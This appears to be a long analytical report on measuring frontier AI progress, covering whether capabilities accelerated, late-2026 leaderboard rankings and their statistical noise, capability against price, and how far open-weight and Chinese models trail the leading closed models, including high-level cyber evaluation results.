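Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) built its series in all four ways. For the named releases, it used the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Besides the ECI, it used three other measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML.

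The earlier analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one, so it could not tell a sudden change from a gradual acceleration. This study compared eight curves for the level of the measure, *y*, over time, *t*.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
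| Bent line | One bend, if the data justify it | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
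| Hyperbola | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

A more flexible curve can nearly always get closer to the points it was fitted to, so Epoch judged the curves on later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted later ones. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The main score was the error over the six months after each cut-off. For the two series made of individual releases, Epoch calculated this error both per release and per day, which guards against the problem in the example above.

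Epoch also checked whether a curve had won by chance. It left out one release at a time, or a tenth of the days, and counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. This shows roughly which curves are close, but it is not a formal significance test.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, however Epoch built the series. Across the three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves fit about as well. The data therefore support a speed-up but don't show whether the pace has settled at a new level or is still rising.

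The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because none had come out. The split's success is therefore better evidence of what happened than of how predictable it was. Ho and colleagues ran a more realistic test by extending a straight line from the start of September 2024, which slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

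"Reasoning" is also shorthand for several changes made within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power while they answered, and trained them to write out their reasoning. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that progress in base models had levelled off and that reasoning kept overall growth going. It also predicted that the gains from reasoning would level off, perhaps soon. They had not levelled off by June 2026. The ECI record rose by 12.5 points, or about 15 a year, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 ten months later.

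WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration.

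### Did the tests change instead?

Lewis proposes that part or all of the acceleration comes from changes in the benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for mathematics, coding and other tasks that require several steps of reasoning. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used date from 2024 or 2025, and only one dates from 2023. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones, so they separate models more sharply.

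Steeper slopes alone would not distort the ECI if its formula were right, because the fit allows for them. A change in the kind of ability tested is harder to correct for. Suppose that models' reasoning improves by a steady 18 points a year and their general knowledge by a steady 5. An index that gives reasoning a quarter of the weight rises by 8.25 points a year. If new tests raise that weight to three-quarters, the index rises by 14.75 points a year. It speeds up as much as the actual ECI did, although neither ability is improving any faster.

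Epoch fits all years together, so the weights do not change on a particular date. But recent models have saturated many of the older tests, so the estimates for early models depend more on those tests, and the estimates for recent models depend more on newer ones.

METR's task set similarly combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single steps that take people seconds, while most of the rest are longer projects. If a project needs 20 steps and a model must get them all right, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate on the project from 36% to 82%, but adds only four percentage points on single-step tasks. Steady improvement can therefore look like acceleration once the tasks that distinguish one model from another are mostly long.

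Lewis points to an odd result that fits this account. If METR's data are edited so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, the model's estimated time horizon falls by about 25%. This happens because METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, and the extra successes make the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. If both measures began to rely on reasoning-heavy tasks just as reasoning models arrived, their agreement about 2024 would not be independent confirmation.

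The WeirdML result fits this theory, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no join between old and new tests. The mathematics index combines an older, less sharp test with newer ones, and Lewis thinks its bend looks smaller than the ECI's, though he admits this may be wishful thinking. Neither observation is strong evidence. Epoch's explanation accounts for WeirdML equally well, and a year of earlier data is too little to choose between the two explanations.

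Epoch's robustness checks don't settle the dispute either. They make it unlikely that frequent releases or one odd model produced the acceleration. But all four versions of the ECI series use the same ECI scores, so if new tests stretched the scale, every version is affected.

Lewis acknowledges that the slopes have less troubling explanations. The newer tests may really be sharper, and the ECI may correct for this properly. Most results also come from recent models with an ECI near 150. Much easier tests, which tend to be older, may look shallow only because these models score close to the maximum on them. He calls his analysis far from conclusive.

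Nguyen and Fithian partly support Lewis on the time horizon. They found a flat stretch in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, just above the join, and their method substantially changed the estimated horizons of models in that range. This makes the date of METR's bend doubtful. But the fast growth continued above 30 minutes, where the flat stretch cannot explain it. On METR's 2025 tasks, the record rose from 30 minutes in October 2024 to 289 minutes in November 2025, doubling about every four months, compared with an average of seven months since 2019. Lewis's broader claim, that long tasks of every length separate models more sharply, could still explain some of this growth.

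Most of the change is still more likely to reflect a real improvement on mathematics and programming tasks. On release, o1-mini scored 136.6, while the best earlier model had 130.0. New benchmarks may have exaggerated this gap by favouring reasoning, but they would not have created it unless o1-mini was much better at reasoning tasks. The evidence for faster progress in AI generally is much weaker, because the three measures that sped up all concentrate on tasks that a program can check, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

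The most direct way to check whether the frontier sped up would be to give models from 2022 to 2026 the same set of tests, covering a wide range of difficulty, under the same conditions. If the bend also appeared in these results, new tests could not have caused it. Researchers can still test many older open-weight models, although few of them were at the frontier. The set would also need tasks that a program cannot easily mark, such as judging an argument, to show how broad any speed-up was.

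Epoch could also refit the ECI using only benchmarks with similar slopes, or only those from before 2024. Lewis did not fit subsets by age, because removing so much data could hide a real acceleration. The result would therefore be informative mainly if the acceleration still appeared. Researchers could avoid this problem by simulating models that improve steadily at both reasoning and knowledge. They could give these models tests with the real benchmarks' release dates and slopes, then count how often the ECI method produces a near-doubling in the rate of progress. If this seldom happened, Lewis's explanation would be much weaker.

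## The model rankings of October and November 2026

Artificial Analysis tests current models on the same nine benchmarks under the same conditions and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. First place on the index changed twice in two weeks.

| Date | Model | Developer | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 1st |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 | 1st |
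| 10 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 1st |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 2nd |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 3rd |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon led by one point while only selected users had access to it. Fable 5.2 then led by a much wider margin. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second and scored five points more than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

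### How the index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index the day before Carbon took the lead. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Best model on 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of files | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office tasks that span several apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
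| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for admitting ignorance | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
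| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Opus 5.5 led overall although it came first on only three tests. A composite of the best result from each test would have scored roughly 64, six points more than Opus 5.5.

The weights can decide the winner when scores are this close. GPT-6 Astra was one point behind Opus 5.5 but much better at science, and would have drawn level if science had counted for about 35% of the index instead of 25%. Carbon's lead depended on a part of AA-Omniscience, worth 5% of the index, that rewards models for not guessing when they don't know the answer. Carbon guessed wrongly in 11% of such cases and Opus 5.5 in 50%, which gave Carbon an advantage of almost two index points. Without this component, Opus 5.5 would have stayed about a point ahead.

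AA-Briefcase results are ratings from pairwise comparisons, so the Artificial Analysis methodology converts them to percentages, with a rating of 500 becoming 0% and one of 2,500 becoming 100%. A 100-point difference in rating is therefore worth 0.75 points on the index. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the comparisons. Using three companies' models limits any bias towards a judge's own model family, but the judges are older than the leading models whose analysis they assess.

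Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on 30 September. Four weeks later, on version 5, Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 at the start of September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), and its successor scored 65 in November on harder tests. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, therefore records the date and version with every score. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to show trends over time.

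### Rankings by preference

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, turns visitors' votes between the answers of two unnamed models into ratings. A model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of the votes between them:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, lists Google's Carbon, Argon and Neon as the top three models in the text ranking for the week to 22 November, with 1,527, 1,520 and 1,513 points. Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which is about nine months older.

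These differences are small. By the formula, voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Fable 5.2's about 53% of the time, and to the 22nd-place model's about 56% of the time. Many questions people ask a chatbot are probably too easy to separate the best models, so tone and layout may decide the vote. Harder requests produce larger gaps. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that when human graders compared interactive 3D scenes, Fable 5.2 rated 69 points above Opus 5.5, which corresponds to winning 60% of comparisons.

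The order also changes with the kind of work. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 came first, Neon second and Carbon fourth in Arena's ranking of agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering. Argon, which was second for text, was eleventh for agents. The agent ranking is closer to the Artificial Analysis order than to Arena's text ranking, so the kind of task may matter more than whether people or tests do the scoring.

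Another ranking, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), puts GPT-6.2 Astra first. Kan and colleagues chose 11 fields in which they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering. Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index supports this finding, as it shows no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. On the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied.

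The rankings agree fairly well on which companies are near the front, but not on which model is best. A buyer can learn more from a ranking based on work similar to their own than from an average of all the rankings.

### What a change of leader shows

Carbon's one-point lead is smaller than the likely measurement error. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has only 70 tasks. A model that can pass 60% of such tasks would typically score about six percentage points higher or lower on a random set of 70, which would change its index score by 0.9 points. The same calculation for all the tests with percentage scores gives a combined error of about 1.5 points. AA-Briefcase and disagreements between judges add further error.

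An error of 2 points (one standard deviation) is therefore a reasonable assumption, though it is probably a little high for comparisons between models, because they all face the same tasks and an unusually easy set helps every model. If the errors are independent and of this size, a one-point lead means a 64% chance that the leader is really better. A three-point lead, such as Fable 5.2's over GPT-6.2 Astra, means an 86% chance.

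Luck also inflates the top score, by an amount that depends on the number of models and the size of the error. Suppose *n* models have the same true ability and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The top score is less than *x* points above the true ability only if all *n* scores are, and the probability of this is

P(top score − true ability < *x*) = Φ(*x*/σ)ⁿ,

where Φ(*x*/σ) is the chance that one model's error is below *x*. With an error of 2 points, each model has an 87% chance of scoring less than 2.26 points above its true ability. For five models, the chance that all of them do is 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Half the time, then, the top score is at least 2.26 points too high. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint because large errors pull it up:

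E[top score − true ability] = σ*n* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

Here φ is the normal curve and the integral runs over all values of *z*. The results below are for an error of 2 points.

| Equally able models | Average overstatement by the top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |

If five equally able models join the first five, the apparent frontier rises by about 0.8 points, although no model is better than before. Record scores will therefore rise slightly faster than actual capability as the number of models grows.

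The bias is much smaller when one model is clearly ahead. If the true abilities of the top five models were 65, 62, 61, 60 and 59, close to the scores in mid-November, the top score would be only about 0.3 points too high on average, because the weaker models would seldom outscore the leader by chance. Chance therefore explains little of Fable 5.2's lead, but it could easily explain Carbon's.

Developers can create the same bias by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let some companies do this privately, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest-rated one will look about 10 points better than it is. That is about as large as the gap between third and seventh place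 in November 2026.

Arena announced rule changes in April 2025, after Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. A simple remedy for the statistical problem is to discard the votes used to choose a version and rate that version again with new votes. If the versions really differ, choosing the best also brings a real improvement, which would still show in the new votes.

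A change of leader is often better evidence of one company's progress than of the field's. At the beginning of September, Google's best model was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Eight weeks later, Google's Carbon led the index, scoring nine points more than the company's previous model, Argon. Carbon raised the top score by only one point. GPT-6.2 Astra did not raise it, although its five-point gain was a large step for OpenAI.

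### Whether restricted models count

Google offered Carbon to selected users at a published price, and Artificial Analysis was able to test it. Carbon was therefore somewhere between an ordinary public release and a model that its developer keeps entirely private. Even the definition in *Frontier Lag*, which covers publicly or commercially available models, doesn't make clear whether Carbon counts.

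Which model counts as the frontier should depend on why the frontier is being measured. Carbon is evidence of what AI could do on 28 October, because an outside tester had measured it. Some users could already do useful or harmful things with it. But a company without an invitation could not buy it, and most researchers could not check the result. For those companies and researchers, Opus 5.5 was still the best model on the index that they could use.

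Artificial Analysis includes such models and can mark them on its charts with the label "No publicly available API", as on its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. This is better than leaving them out, because readers can remove them if they wish. A historical series should also record the dates of each model's first outside test and its general release. Otherwise, a company that moves from open releases to invitations will appear to speed up or slow down, depending on which date the analyst uses. For Carbon, the choice changes the October frontier by only one point.

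### Capability against price

The best model is often too expensive for routine work, so Artificial Analysis also calculates each model's cost per task on the index from its prices and the number of tokens it uses. A model is on the Pareto frontier of capability and price if no other model scores as high for less money or higher for the same money. The following table applies this test to five models from late October.

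| Model | Index score | Cost per task | On the frontier of these five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $7.76 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | No, Carbon is better and cheaper |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | $7.68 | No, both OpenAI models are better and cheaper |

A buyer without access to Carbon has to remove it from the table, which puts Opus 5.5 back on the frontier. Restricted access therefore affects the frontier more than it affects the top score.

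In November, it became cheaper to match an earlier score, while the highest-scoring AI became more expensive. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's 57 points at about 15% of its cost, or roughly $0.94 a task. Fable 5.2 achieved the highest score yet, at $26.54 and 44 minutes a task. It scored four points more than Neon but cost about four times as much.

Neon's clearest advantage was in coding. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compared coding agents, each pairing a model with its developer's own software.

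| Model | Coding Agent Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon matched both Claude models at about half their cost. Carbon had also scored 59 on this index in October, but scored 55 in the November comparison. Opus 5.5 fell from 62 to 58 in the same period, so the cause was probably a change in the tests or in how Artificial Analysis ran them. Anyone who compared Neon's score with Carbon's October score would have missed an improvement of about four points.

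The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Neon's tokens are 25% cheaper than Carbon's at standard prices, but Neon uses about 15% more of them, and its cost per task on the main index is only 17% lower. Effort settings affect the cost even more. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 a task and 58 at maximum effort for ten times as much. Google also complicated comparisons by temporarily offering Argon and Carbon at half price when it launched them.

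*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a capability scale to estimate how fast prices have fallen. A common method tracks the price of each existing model from month to month. It misses most of the change because companies seldom alter those prices and instead release better models at similar prices. For example, if a company sells a model for $10 and then releases one with twice the capability for $10, neither model's price has changed, but a buyer now gets more for the same money.

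Zhu estimates how price depends on capability and then compares the price of equal capability in different months. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Tracking the prices of existing models gives a fall of only 7%. The entire estimated decline took place in 2025, with no clear change in the first seven months of 2026.

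The estimate of how fast the price of capability falls depends heavily on the distances between models on the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the models stayed in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.998). Yet the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 53% to 30% under one common correction for measurement error. Lewis's objection to treating capability scores as an interval scale therefore matters in practice, because the price estimate can be very uncertain even when the ranking is nearly certain.

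Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. The data on token use came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which he had to apply to earlier months. The price may still have fallen, as it did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but one pair of models is not enough to establish how prices moved across the market.

Zhu also found that measurement error was smaller for the leading models. The median standard error was 0.187 in one outer fifth of the capability range and 0.084 in the fifth nearest the frontier. Among ten equally able models, the top score would overstate capability by an average of 0.13 units with the smaller error and 0.29 with the larger.

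The smaller errors for leading models are encouraging for frontier measurement, but they do not show that the top of the scale is free from the problems of saturation. Zhu's statistical model assumes the same amount of noise on the log-odds scale for every score, so it treats a score of 99% as locating an AI model as precisely as a score of 50%. The errors therefore leave out the precision lost on saturated tests. They are probably smaller because of the number and quality of the tests that leading models have taken.

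## How far open-weight and Chinese models trail the leaders

The models at the top of the Artificial Analysis index in October and November 2026 all came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These American companies keep their best models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are some way behind. So are Chinese models, many of which are also open-weight. Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, the time it takes a follower to reach a level of capability after the leaders do.

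### From points to months

To measure a lag, an analyst takes the follower's best score today, finds the day the leaders first reached that score, and counts the time since. If the follower's best score on day *t* is *c*, and F is the leaders' frontier, the lag is

L(*t*) = *t* − (first day *s* on which F(*s*) ≥ *c*).

When the frontier rises steadily, the lag in time equals the gap in points divided by the frontier's pace. At 14 ECI points a year, a gap of 7 points is six months. At 8 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period before April 2024, the same gap is ten and a half months. The gap in points and the lag in months can therefore move in opposite directions. If a follower was 7 points behind at the old pace and is 8 points behind at the new one, its lag has shrunk from ten and a half months to under seven.

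*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses the same scale over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368.

| Open-weight model | Score | Points behind | First closed model at that level | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) | 337 | 31 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
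| Ergo (Amazon, US) | 323 | 45 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

Ergo trails the frontier by about one and a half times as many points as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by almost twice as much time, because the frontier rises in uneven steps.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better follower comes out. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model beat it on this index, the lag had reached about 190 days by early November, when K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. Estimates made at release therefore measure the lag at its shortest and come out lower than a daily average, which includes the long gaps between releases.

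The release date can also be ambiguous. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. By those dates, K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind as a Chinese model and 64 days behind as an open-weight one.

A gap in points can change much faster than a lag. In October, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). In between, Fable 5.2 raised the top score and Artificial Analysis changed the tests. By contrast, Raschka's lag for K3.1 Pro grew by less than half in its first month.

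### Estimates of general capability

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leaders by four months, or 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11), since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points, for the period since January 2023.

At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would be a lag of almost seven months, not four. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for catching up. Epoch resamples its benchmark scores many times, refits the index each time, and counts a follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the follower's estimated ECI had to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would be six months.

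Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, shows how much this rule can change the estimated lag. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by Raschka's method. But a lead of 1.9 points may not be statistically significant. If K2.6 counts as level with every leader before GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), which OpenAI released on 5 February, its lag is only two and a half months.

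Epoch's rule avoids treating tiny differences as real, but it favours followers. The less certain a follower's score is, the harder it is to show that an earlier leader was better, and the shorter the measured lag becomes. The six-month figure is closer to what most readers understand by "behind".

Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, had trailed the leaders by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The data run to about the end of 2025, so they don't cover the 2026 Kimi and GLM models.

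In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models. Its evaluation used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks use questions that developers could not have trained on: a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built.

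CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a lag of about four months.

### Estimates for cybersecurity

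Cybersecurity gets separate attention because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use. The UK AI Security Institute treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

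The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the model ten times on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and it can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

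GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, where it matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). CAISI also judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

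Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic instead measure how long an ability takes to spread. They describe their company's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated, complete cyber exploits on its own, and found that about five months later GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits. This doesn't establish that the two models are equally good at it, so the method can give a shorter lag than an index does.

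AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the first test of this, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June. K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, about five months later, so the lag had roughly held even though the frontier had moved quickly.

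### Why the answers differ

Estimates of the lag for the same two models range from about two to eight months. The first row of the table comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and some CAISI figures are derived from the release dates of the models CAISI named.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
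| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | no separate figure | about 4 months |
| CAISI, all domains | about 8 months | about 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | over 7 months | just under 7 months |

All these figures are lags at release, so waiting time between releases cannot explain the spread. Most of it must come from differences between the tests. Even the order of the two models depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro is closer to the frontier than the other model on the Artificial Analysis index, but further from it on every other measure that covers both.

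Kimi K3 is an extreme case. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces). scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that Fable 5 was then 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven, so at face value there was no lag.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US models' odds of success were almost seven times as high. But ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, and CAISI's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability has a wider uncertainty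 interval than its estimates for other models because it relies on this one test.

Trailing developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose data are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Tuning would produce such a difference and may be one reason for CAISI's long lags. But the private benchmarks could also measure skills in which open models are weaker for other reasons, and the study has only about 110 data points. A better check would compare public and private questions written for the same test.

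Saturated benchmarks can also make a lag look shorter than it is. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides its comparison into eras and compares models on benchmarks that defined the state of the art in each.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could make the results uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak exploit results. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write exploits, so their answers would contain few examples to learn from.

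Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's progress. 佘 reports that the company credits its own changes to the model's architecture and training, and that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is weak evidence against distillation, because Moonshot could have collected the American models' answers earlier or got past the defences. The new architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, since a model can benefit from both.

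Nearly all these estimates compare followers with publicly available models. Raschka and Epoch note that closed laboratories may have reached the same capability levels earlier with unreleased models. The lag behind the best existing model could therefore be longer than any figure above, and outsiders cannot calculate the difference from public scores.

### Two divides

News reports often treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between China and the United States. For example, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* compares Chinese open-weight models with American frontier models, which differ in both openness and country of origin. A reader can't tell from such a figure how much of the gap comes from each difference.

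The two gaps are similar now because the best open-weight model is Chinese, but that was not always the case. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, in 2024, it was only 71 days behind the closed frontier. Strong American open models help explain why Epoch's average lag since 2023 was shorter for open-weight models than for Chinese ones, although differences in method may also contribute. Some Chinese models are also closed, such as Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered only through its own service.

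Among open-weight models, Chinese models are ahead of American ones. By Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo is 84 days further behind the closed frontier than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies lead overall because of their closed models, which are their strongest.

A company's decision to publish or withhold a model's weights could change how far open-weight models trail the leaders without changing how far Chinese models do. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, the open-weight lag would fall to zero, but Chinese models would be as far behind as before. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, its next model could still narrow the Chinese lag while the open-weight lag kept growing.

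### What a short lag implies

A lag that stays at about four months means followers have improved roughly as fast as leaders. This is a considerable achievement, but it doesn't show that they could have set the same pace with nobody ahead of them. Followers know that a given level is possible, can study the models that reached it, and may be able to train on those models' answers.

Matching a capability level that another developer has already reached also seems to take less compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which has an ECI of 148.2. Its estimate for GPT-5, which scored 150 and came out almost six months earlier, is about 11 times as high. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and better training methods could explain much of the difference. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Moonshot could pass the leaders with similar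 compute.

There is little evidence so far that followers can lead overall. In Epoch's data to the end of 2025, American developers built every model that had been at the ECI frontier since 2023. Followers have already matched the leaders on individual tests. In late October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result on Artificial Analysis's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, although 佘 had just reported it 0.7 points behind Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark.

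Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term gap as more a question of economics than of ability. Closed laboratories can fund further research with their revenue and may be able to train their models directly on user feedback.

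A pause by the leaders would be the clearest test of whether followers depend on the leaders' models. Dependent followers would slow down as they approached the leaders' level, while followers with enough ideas and computing power of their own would pass it. A short lag is compatible with either outcome, so a government can't use it to predict how long its companies would stay ahead if they paused.

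Whether trailing models can take the lead matters less for security, because a model can be good enough to build attacks while behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, which was several months behind and which anyone could download. The model turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

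## Pretraining loss as a measure of the frontier

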